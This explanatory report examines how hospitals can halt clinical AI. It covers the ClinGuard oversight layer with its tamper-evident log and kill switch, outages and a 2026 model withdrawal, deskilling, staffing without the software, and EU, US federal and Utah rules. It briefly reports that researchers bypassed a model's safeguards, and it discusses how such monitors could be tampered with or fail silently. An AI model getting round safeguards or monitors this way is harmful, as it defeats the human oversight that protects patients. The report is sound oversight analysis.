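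Federal rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids are stricter than HIPAA, which requires hospitals to examine activity but sets no interval. Under *§ 21.1311.215 Internal audit trail*, as reproduced by FindLaw, pharmacy software must analyse the audit trail at least once every calendar day and produce an incident report, and the pharmacy must report any security incident within one business day. A daily automatic check would suit pause records because it would find a pause that somebody forgot to lift, or a model that stopped without an order.

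### ClinGuard and its tests so far

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Duke University that combines a hash-chained log with a kill switch for AI agents. The system is a separate layer between the agent and the health record. The agent can only propose an action, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. ClinGuard checks the proposal against the hospital's written rules and a fixed snapshot of the patient's data. It then approves the action, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

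For each decision, the log stores hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the check and the action, together with the versions of the rules that applied. The hashes prevent anyone from later claiming that the agent had information that arrived only after its decision. ClinGuard also signs each entry digitally so investigators can tell which component wrote it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a privileged user could still cut off the end of the log, or replace both the log and the software that verifies it. Their design therefore requires write-once storage, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and an outside witness that regularly receives a copy of the latest hash.

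The kill switch shuts down a whole type of work, such as nursing home referrals. ClinGuard can also automatically require human approval for each of an agent's actions, or limit the agent to drafting, after near misses, delays or unequal results between groups of patients. One alarm, meant to catch silent failure, triggers a review if ClinGuard starts approving every proposal and no rule has changed recently. The approvals would look the same whether the agent was making no mistakes or ClinGuard had stopped checking properly.

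ClinGuard has not been used in live care. The researchers tested it on one workstation with simulated patients and records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital stays. They introduced one of five faults, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data, into each valid test case. They then counted how often the expected check flagged the faulty version but not the original. It did so for 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals based on simulated patients and 87.4% of 500 based on MIMIC-IV. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so mistakes that nobody anticipated could be much harder to catch.

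ClinGuard never approved a transaction in these tests, partly because the test records lacked forms and contact details that its rules required. The results are therefore little evidence of how well it would supervise an agent that was completing work, or of whether staff would tolerate its objections.

Adding an entry to the log took less than 0.04 milliseconds at the median, even with 100,000 entries already in it, and verifying all 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second, so speed is no reason for a hospital to omit a hash chain. The kill switch acted in 0.131 milliseconds. In the overnight case, 15 minutes passed between the nurse's discovery and the halt, almost all spent on telephone calls and logins, so a faster switch would not have prevented any wrong orders.

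Duke plans a trial in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly assigned times. Each unit will first run it silently and then require human approval for every action that affects anyone outside the hospital. The main measures are how long it takes to arrange a nursing home place and how much work staff have to redo. The trial will also count near misses and the unsafe actions that ClinGuard intercepts. A board will oversee the kill switch, and the conditions for using it will be set in advance. The trial would be a good opportunity to halt the agent without warning and measure how long staff take to notice.

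## The July 2024 outage, the June 2026 model withdrawal, and care without the software

A hospital that orders a pause can choose when it happens and warn the wards, but it can do neither when a supplier's mistake or a government order stops the software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed computers in hospitals across the United States. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer on the day a government order arrived. A hospital's rules on who may stop a system don't help in these cases, so its patients depend on how well staff can work without the software.

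### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. The update the company sent out that day contained a programming error that made Windows computers crash and restart. Someone had to repair each affected machine in person, which took many organisations hours or even days.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the disruption from outside the hospitals. They were already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware attacks, so they had figures for the two weeks before the update. The study covered 2,232 hospitals in organisations that use Epic's health record. Software tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted the replies. Every two and a half hours, it tested the connections that outside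 programs use to read the health record. A hospital counted as disrupted if its number of replies differed from the usual level by at least two standard deviations, or if its record connection stopped responding.

By these measures, 759 hospitals (34%) had a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans flagged 553 of them, and the record connections identified the other 206. Some of the 553 may be false alarms, because if the counts followed a normal distribution, chance alone would put about 100 of the 2,232 hospitals outside the limit in any one round of scans. The record connections are clearer evidence, with 128 failures that day against an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

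Four researchers then visited the web addresses of 1,098 disrupted services and read the code behind the pages to work out what each service was for.

| Type of service | Number disrupted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 (22%) | Staff access to patients' records, viewing of scans, fetal monitoring, documents for transfers between hospitals |
| Running the hospital | 169 (15%) | Staff rotas, bill payment, networked printers |
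| Research | 58 (5%) | Clinical trial databases, enrolment of patients |
| Irrelevant to care, or unidentified | 631 (57%) | Test systems, donation pages |

The last group includes services that the researchers could not identify, so the true number of patient care services may be higher than 239.

Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, 321 (58%) were back within six hours and 43 (8%) were down for more than 48 hours. The paper describes the 321 and 43 as counts of services, but its percentages are correct only with the number of hospitals as the denominator. The record connections were out for a median of 5.1 hours.

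The study does not show what happened to patients. A system that outsiders could not reach may still have been running inside the hospital, and the scans would have missed many crashed computers behind a firewall. Systems in a commercial cloud, where the San Diego sepsis model COMPOSER runs, were also harder to measure.

The outage also disrupted the tools that a manual fallback relies on, which is the most worrying result for anyone planning an AI pause. A nurse who loses a sepsis alert is supposed to go by vital signs and laboratory results, but hospitals whose health record systems went down lost easy access to those as well. Some hospitals also had outages in their heart monitoring systems. Each AI tool therefore needs one fallback for when only the AI is off and another that works on paper when the health record system is down too.

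A fallback may also need to last much longer than six hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the outage, reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital into downtime procedures, they last more than 24 days on average. Asking the day shift to stay late would cover six hours but not several weeks.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

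Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company's other models kept working.

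The order followed a security finding unrelated to medicine. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that this did not justify a withdrawal, and found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Monitoring alert rates and accuracy would not have warned a hospital of the withdrawal, because the model's clinical performance had not changed.

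Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all customers. |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services. |
| No date given in advance | Fable 5 returns on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, "as quickly as possible". |

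Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 19 days, and possibly longer for customers who reached it through another company's cloud. Hospitals following the sector guide would assess the effects of losing an AI system for up to a week. That is too short for a withdrawal like this one, so they should also assess the effects of losing it for a month.

The restored product was also slightly different. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Perez notes that Fable 5 had diverted some requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model from the start. A hospital tool that sends a question about a toxin or a virus might therefore get its answer from a different model from the one the hospital tested. Whenever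 a withdrawn model is restored, a hospital should rerun its own tests, even if the model's name is unchanged.

No hospital or other health organisation is publicly known to have lost a clinical tool in the withdrawal. Anthropic named no affected customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries, where more than a hundred executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. The Congressional Research Service's later review, *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), mentions no health organisation either. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, hardly enough time for a hospital to test and deploy a new model.

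The closest example to a clinical case involves the health software company Commure (2026), which announced on 10 June that it could apply models of this class across its platform, including for patient phone calls, intake interviews and medical coding. If any of its customers were relying on Fable 5 two days later, they would have had to move their work to another model that evening, but no public record shows whether this happened.

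Some health organisations may have lost a security tool instead. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, including some unnamed ones in healthcare. Any healthcare partners that had moved to Mythos 5 by 12 June would have been using it to find software flaws. Losing it could delay repairs but would not directly interrupt care.

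### Several tools, one model

Earlier in 2026, the US health department, a government body rather than a hospital, abruptly lost access to Anthropic's models. On Friday 27 February, after a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, allowing six months for a phase-out. The health department moved much faster. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that staff got a warning that Friday, and NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that they lost access on the Monday. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects.

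The FDA, which is part of the department, already offered Google's Gemini alongside Claude in its in-house AI tool, Elsa, so staff could start moving their work before they lost access to Claude. But one FDA employee, speaking anonymously, told NOTUS that the change would wipe out 18 months of effort, because the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write instructions for Claude. The employee also doubted that Gemini could replace it. This is one person's opinion, but instructions refined on one model may well work worse on another. A hospital that keeps a spare model should test its own instructions on it before an emergency.

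Hospitals are starting to build many tools on a single model. *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Banner Health, a 33-hospital system based in Phoenix. Banner has offered a private chatbot built on Anthropic's technology to all of its more than 55,000 employees, and uses Claude to summarise cancer patients' charts. It planned to extend the tool to its call centre, billing and supply chain. If Anthropic withdrew the underlying model, all of these could stop at once.

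The chart summaries would be the hardest to replace. Preparing one by hand takes about eight hours because a patient's records can run to hundreds of pages. A clinic that saw five such patients a day would need 40 extra hours of work daily, enough to occupy five people full time. Doctors would probably use a shorter summary instead, and the hospital should decide in advance what that summary must contain.

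Spreading AI tools across suppliers gives a hospital more small failures and fewer large ones. Suppose a hospital has five AI tools, and any given model is unavailable 1% of the time. If all five tools share a model, they are all down together 1% of the time. If each uses a different model, and the models fail independently, at least one tool is down 4.9% of the time, but two or more are down together only 0.1% of the time. The average amount of lost service is the same in both cases. Using several suppliers is usually better, because staff can cover for one missing tool much more easily than for five.

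But separate models may not fail independently. Five suppliers can rent computers from the same cloud company, and in July 2024 the shared weak point was a security program with no clinical function. Ordinary faults also continue during larger disruptions. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic had a service incident on 23 June, during the Fable 5 suspension, and had not published a cause.

A hospital may not know which of its tools share a model. Commure told existing customers that they would keep the same deployment, workflows and connections when the new models arrived. This is convenient, but it means that a supplier can replace the model without changing what staff see. If a model is withdrawn, the supplier might switch to another overnight, and staff would keep using a tool that nobody at the hospital had tested with the new model. The hospital's inventory of AI tools should therefore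 list the model behind each tool and the company that hosts that model. The contract should require the supplier to tell the hospital about any substitution, and to let the hospital refuse it and use the manual fallback instead.

A hospital also can't choose when a manufacturer issues a recall, but it gets more information to act on. The notice normally identifies the product and the fault, which helps staff decide whether to stop using a device at once or wait for a correction. Many recalls are corrections, in which the customer keeps the product. But a correction can fail, as Tandem's first repair of its insulin pump app did, so a hospital should keep its fallback ready until it has checked that the fault is gone.

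### Whether staff can still do the work

Every fallback described so far assumes that staff can still do the task as well as they did before they had the AI. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

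*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI software, at the end of 2021, with the three months after. Once the software was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

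| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, examinations without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, examinations with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in one more patient for every 17 examinations. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

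The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. One possibility is workload, since the centres' examinations rose by 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and hurried doctors may find less. The last row of the table also complicates the researchers' explanation, because doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill was larger than the help the software gave, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

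Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change of habit is more plausible. Doctors who expect the software to mark growths may search the screen less actively, even on days when it is off. The effect on the patient is the same, but a habit might recover within days of a halt, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

If the effect is real, it weakens the case for the advice, often given to hospitals, that staff should work without AI now and then to maintain their skills. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Practice may also need to include feedback, such as a colleague reviewing the recordings for missed growths.

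The result also affects the decision to pause. To estimate the loss from switching AI off, hospitals need up-to-date figures on unaided work, because the comparison they would naturally make, with how staff performed before they had AI, can mislead them. In the Polish figures, that comparison suggests a halt would raise detection from 25.3% to 28.4%, but the more recent unaided rate suggests a fall to 22.4%. Hospitals can get current figures by measuring unaided work during planned tests of the fallback.

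### Staffing a radiology department without AI triage

A fallback may also need more people. Suppose an AI triage tool stops, and the department goes back to reading scans in order of arrival. One radiologist covers a 12-hour shift. Scans arrive at random, averaging nine an hour, and take an average of six minutes each to read, so the radiologist is busy for an average of 54 minutes an hour. Reading times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution). When the tool is working, it moves 10% of scans to the front of the queue, including nine out of ten critical ones. These figures are all assumptions, and a real department should use its own.

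A new scan first has to wait for the radiologist to finish the one in progress. There is a 90% chance that the radiologist is busy, and an average of six minutes left if so, which makes 5.4 minutes. The scan must also wait for those ahead of it. In order of arrival, the average wait before reading starts is

W = 5.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 54 minutes

where 0.9 is the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up. A scan that the AI has moved to the front waits only behind other such scans, which take up 0.09 of the time:

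W = 5.4 / (1 − 0.09) = 5.9 minutes

The remaining scans wait 59 minutes on average. Since the AI misses one critical scan in ten, the average wait for a critical scan with AI is 0.9 × 5.9 + 0.1 × 59, or about 11 minutes.

The table compares this with three ways of working without the tool. In the last row, a colleague looks at each new scan for one minute and moves the 10% that look worst up the queue, which catches eight out of ten critical scans.

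| Arrangement | Average wait for a critical scan | Extra staff time per shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage, one radiologist | 11 minutes | None |
| Order of arrival, one radiologist | 54 minutes | None |
| Order of arrival, two radiologists | 1.5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Colleague sorts the scans, one radiologist | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |

With no extra staff, critical scans wait about five times as long as they did with AI. The example leaves out urgent marks from the referring doctor, which would shorten the wait when someone already suspected a critical finding.

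A second radiologist more than makes up for the missing tool, because scans rarely have to queue. For a six-hour outage, typical of July 2024, the department needs six extra radiologist hours, which it could probably find by calling someone in. For a 19-day withdrawal it needs 228 hours, or nearly six working weeks, which few departments could find at short notice. Having a colleague sort the scans takes only 34 hours over the same 19 days and keeps most of the benefit, but the colleague must be available throughout the shift and skilled enough to spot the critical scans.

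The radiologist cannot do the sorting alone. Nine one-minute looks plus 54 minutes of reading make 63 minutes of work every hour, so the queue would grow all day.

The same thing happens if the triage tool shares a model with another tool. Suppose the model also drafts the radiologist's reports, saving one minute per scan. If the model stops, each scan takes seven minutes instead of six, and nine scans again need 63 minutes an hour, so the department needs a second radiologist to keep up. A department that had tested each tool's fallback separately would miss this, because one radiologist can still keep up if only the triage tool stops. It should test them together by switching off everything that depends on the model for a morning, with a second radiologist standing by.

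## Legal duties to be able to stop: the EU AI Act, US federal agencies and Utah's prescribing pilots

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will soon require developers to build a way of stopping high-risk systems, and require hospitals to stop using a system that they have reason to think is dangerous. A hospital will have to stop even if its radiology department lacks the staff for a long halt. US hospitals have no general duty of this kind. Federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, while Utah, which lets AI renew and issue some prescriptions, relies on its agreements with each company.

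### Which hospital systems the EU Act covers, and from when

Most clinical AI tools are high-risk under the Act, according to *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

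The duties were due to apply in August 2026, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An emergency triage tool could fall into both groups, so a hospital that uses one should prepare for the December 2027 date.

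Many tools now in use may stay exempt for longer. The Act covers a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed revising the medical device rules so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to devices. Hospitals planning around the 2028 date will need to check the status of that proposal.

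The extra time is useful because only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in a survey for the EU cited by Dennstädt and colleagues. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The stop button and the duty to suspend

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk systems that let the people overseeing them ignore, override or reverse the output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer could argue that a simple tool needs less.

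The Act does not define a safe state. Standards for closed-loop devices already cover much of what it means for an insulin pump. For a sepsis alert or an agent with half-finished orders, the developer has to choose a safe state, and the choice may not suit every ward. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, so a hospital should check there for what the system does after a halt. If they mention only that the software closes, the hospital should ask what happens to pending orders.

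Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The EU lawmakers therefore required a second person before an action that could harm someone, but not before a halt. The US sector guide, read strictly, does require a second person before a halt.

Under Article 26, a hospital that uses an AI system, which the Act calls a deployer, must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the developer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. The Article mentions the notice first, but a ward should suspend use before sending it.

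"Reason to consider" is a fairly low bar, since the hospital need not prove that anyone has been harmed. But "risk" is narrower in EU product law than in ordinary speech, and means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A sepsis model that is wrong in seven alerts out of eight would not qualify if the developer had disclosed that figure and the hospital had accepted it. Michigan's surge of alerts in April 2020 is harder to classify, because the alerts had become unmanageable but nobody had shown that the model was less accurate. A cautious hospital would have treated the complaints as sufficient reason.

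The invented overnight case is easier to judge, because by 02:15 the doctor has found several double doses that nobody approved, which plainly gives the hospital reason to consider the agent dangerous. Assuming the agent counts as high-risk, the hospital would have to stop using it. If hospital rules made staff wait another 20 minutes for a second approver while ten more wrong orders went through, the hospital might find that delay hard to defend.

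### Device law and logs

AI that is a medical device must satisfy both the device rules and the AI Act. Dennstädt and colleagues describe the two as complementary, with the device rules covering clinical safety and performance and the AI Act covering matters such as transparency and bias. Human oversight falls under the AI Act, which is why the stop button appears in that Act.

To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act limits serious incident reporting for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers must instead report harm to a patient's health under the medical device rules, within 15 days for a serious incident, ten days if someone has died and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. The hospital also has a duty to suspend use, so it cannot keep a dangerous device running while the manufacturer investigates.

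Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help to identify a risk. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of hospitals. Other laws may require a longer period.

Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for the failures that are hardest to notice. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the amiodarone alert began to fail after a drug code changed in November 2009, and nobody noticed until February 2013. If the hospital had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had none from the first two and a half years of the failure. Storage is cheap, so hospitals should keep records of halts and settings changes for much longer, even if they delete the bulkier logs of individual scores.

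The Act also does not require the log to show who stopped a system or why. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must record who confirmed each match. A clinical AI system could comply even if the only sign of a halt in its log were a gap between two scores.

### What the Act leaves to the hospital

The EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could assign it to one data scientist who works office hours, and a nurse who sees a wrong dose at night would have no power to act. "Authority" ought to mean that at least one person on every shift can stop the system without asking anyone, but the Act does not say so.

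The Act is equally unspecific about evidence, giving no figure for how far accuracy may fall or how many complaints amount to a reason for concern. This is understandable in a law that covers uses from exam marking to border control, but it means that two hospitals facing the same fault could reach different decisions and both claim to have complied.

The largest gap is that Article 26 requires a hospital to suspend use but sets no conditions for resuming it. The developer must correct a system that breaks the rules, and an authority can demand corrections or order a withdrawal. If the authority takes no action and the developer reports that it has fixed the fault, the hospital must decide whether to believe the developer. The US sector guide is better here because it requires retesting the model on data from the incident period.

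### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

These gaps are common. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for his 2026 study of stopping powers. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or be able to stop it. None fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

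Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful system. He started with some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different companies coded the incidents independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents, or about 970.

Using two models guards against errors specific to one, but both may wrongly record that nobody switched the system off if an account of the incident omits the shutdown. The sample probably also over-represents cases where nobody stopped the system, because a system stopped in time may do no harm and so never enter a collection of harmful incidents. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop a failing AI system, especially for hospitals, since the incidents come from every field.

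The analysis covered why nobody had made a stop where one was possible. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of authority to act. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly a lack of technical means. A hospital that uses an agent may therefore need a working way to stop it before addressing the policy. In the overnight case, the doctor had neither the authority to halt the agent nor a control on the ward.

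People may fail to stop a system even when they have a working switch and the right to use it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts transit station, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was beside him, and anyone could have pressed it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Nurses are trained to respond to emergencies and would probably do better, but hospitals that give them a stop button should have them practise using it.

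### US federal agencies

Congress has not created federal rules for stopping AI, though a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. Perez finds that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. For now, the closest US equivalent to the EU duty applies only to the government's own AI.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, including their health. It applies to federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, but it does not bind private hospitals.

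It requires high-impact AI to have, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. It also requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply.

Unlike the EU duty, the second provision requires a stop when there is a failure to comply. A veterans' hospital could have to switch off a sepsis model that saves lives because nobody had completed the impact assessment. An agency's chief AI officer can prevent that with a written waiver if meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. However, a tool that meets every requirement can still start giving wrong doses overnight, and the memorandum does not specify who on the ward may stop it. The monitoring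 it requires should eventually reveal the fault, but a patient may need someone to act within minutes.

A compliance deadline can also force an agency to stop several tools on the same day, as can the withdrawal of a shared model. An agency that expects to miss the deadline would do better to shut its tools down one at a time beforehand.

### How Utah's pilots work

Utah's agreements cover AI that takes over a doctor's task, which neither the EU Act nor the federal memorandum addresses in detail. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax certain state rules for one company and one product for a limited time, under what Utah Code (2024) calls a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, must also sign the agreement.

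The first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Patients open an account, prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The AI checks the label against a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

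Four more companies have followed. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and August AI's system renews prescriptions for stable adults. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions for it. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan pelvic floor exercises, and physical therapists review the plans at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

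Physician review becomes lighter in stages. The table combines information from the Doctronic agreement, the state's summary of the Legion agreement and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Pilot | Physicians approve every prescription first | Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Physicians review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
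| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | Two physicians approve each one, until agreement is at least 95% over hundreds of cases and the AI has missed no compulsory handover | Weekly | At least 10% each month |

News coverage describes Nolla's stages differently. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

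The change to Doctronic's first stage was a clear improvement. Doctronic's list covers nearly 200 medicines, from antihistamines to blood thinners, so a first stage of 250 patients would have averaged little more than one patient per medicine. The AI could have advanced to the next stage after renewing mostly allergy tablets. Under the new rule, it has to qualify separately for each group of medicines. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

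### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI whose true rate of disagreement with physicians was 4% would have only about a 3% chance of passing, so the test is quite good at catching an AI that is often wrong.

It is much weaker against rare, dangerous errors. If such errors occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit of p = 3/n. After 250 cases without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. After all 1,250 cases in the first two stages, it could still be 0.24%, or 24 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. The monthly 5% sample would include, on average, about one of those 24.

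The value of agreement as evidence also depends on how clinicians review the cases. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first is making what the medicine studies call a primed check. In Westbrook's study, where most checks were primed, checking made no significant difference to errors. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, but it is much stronger evidence if the clinicians reached their own decision before seeing the AI's. The state could test whether seeing the recommendation affects agreement, with little extra work, by hiding it from reviewers in a random fifth of cases and comparing the rates of agreement.

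The slides also describe the AI as generally too cautious, which is the safer way to err. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, adds that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. All of this comes from the stage when a clinician approved every renewal, so it is better evidence about the AI and clinicians together than about the AI alone.

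### Who can stop Doctronic's AI

The Doctronic agreement lets either the office or the company end the whole arrangement at any time and for any reason, but it has no clause for suspending the AI. Several other people can stop a single prescription renewal.

| Who | What they can stop | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own renewal, by asking for a physician | Any |
| Pharmacist | A single renewal, by referring it to a Doctronic physician | Clinical concern |
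| The AI itself | A single renewal, by passing it to a physician | Complex case, conflicting information or a possible problem with the medicine |
| Doctronic | The whole pilot | Any |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | The whole pilot | Any |
| Medical Licensing Board | Nothing; it can only advise | – |

The doctor who wrote the original prescription is not on this list. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, the office's director, told the medical board that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice was the patient's. A doctor who knows that a patient's kidneys are failing might therefore have no direct way to stop the AI from renewing a drug that the kidneys must clear. The AI asks about recent illness, but the patient may not know about the kidney failure or may not mention it.

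Ending the agreement also has a legal effect but does not itself switch off the AI. Once one side gives notice, Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement, and prescribing by AI becomes unlawful again. That gives the company a strong reason to switch the AI off, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so and does not require anyone to confirm that it has stopped.

The office has a milder option, although the agreement does not call it a pause. Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the office requires, so the office could presumably order it to return every renewal to physician approval. This would be a good safe state because patients would still get their medicines. An explicit clause giving the office this power, with a telephone number and a deadline in hours, would be better than having to work it out during an emergency.

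The process is slower if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations under the agreement. The office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Missing a benchmark prevents the AI from advancing to the next stage but does not stop it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The pilot could also end if new legislation affects the agreement and the parties cannot settle on a new one. The agreement then ends from the day the law took effect. Federal law is a particular uncertainty because a Utah agreement can relax only state rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. If the FDA decided to intervene, the AI might have to stop as abruptly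 as Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

### The medical board's call for suspension

The one public attempt to stop Doctronic's AI failed within a day. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension until further discussion. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the AI was in use.

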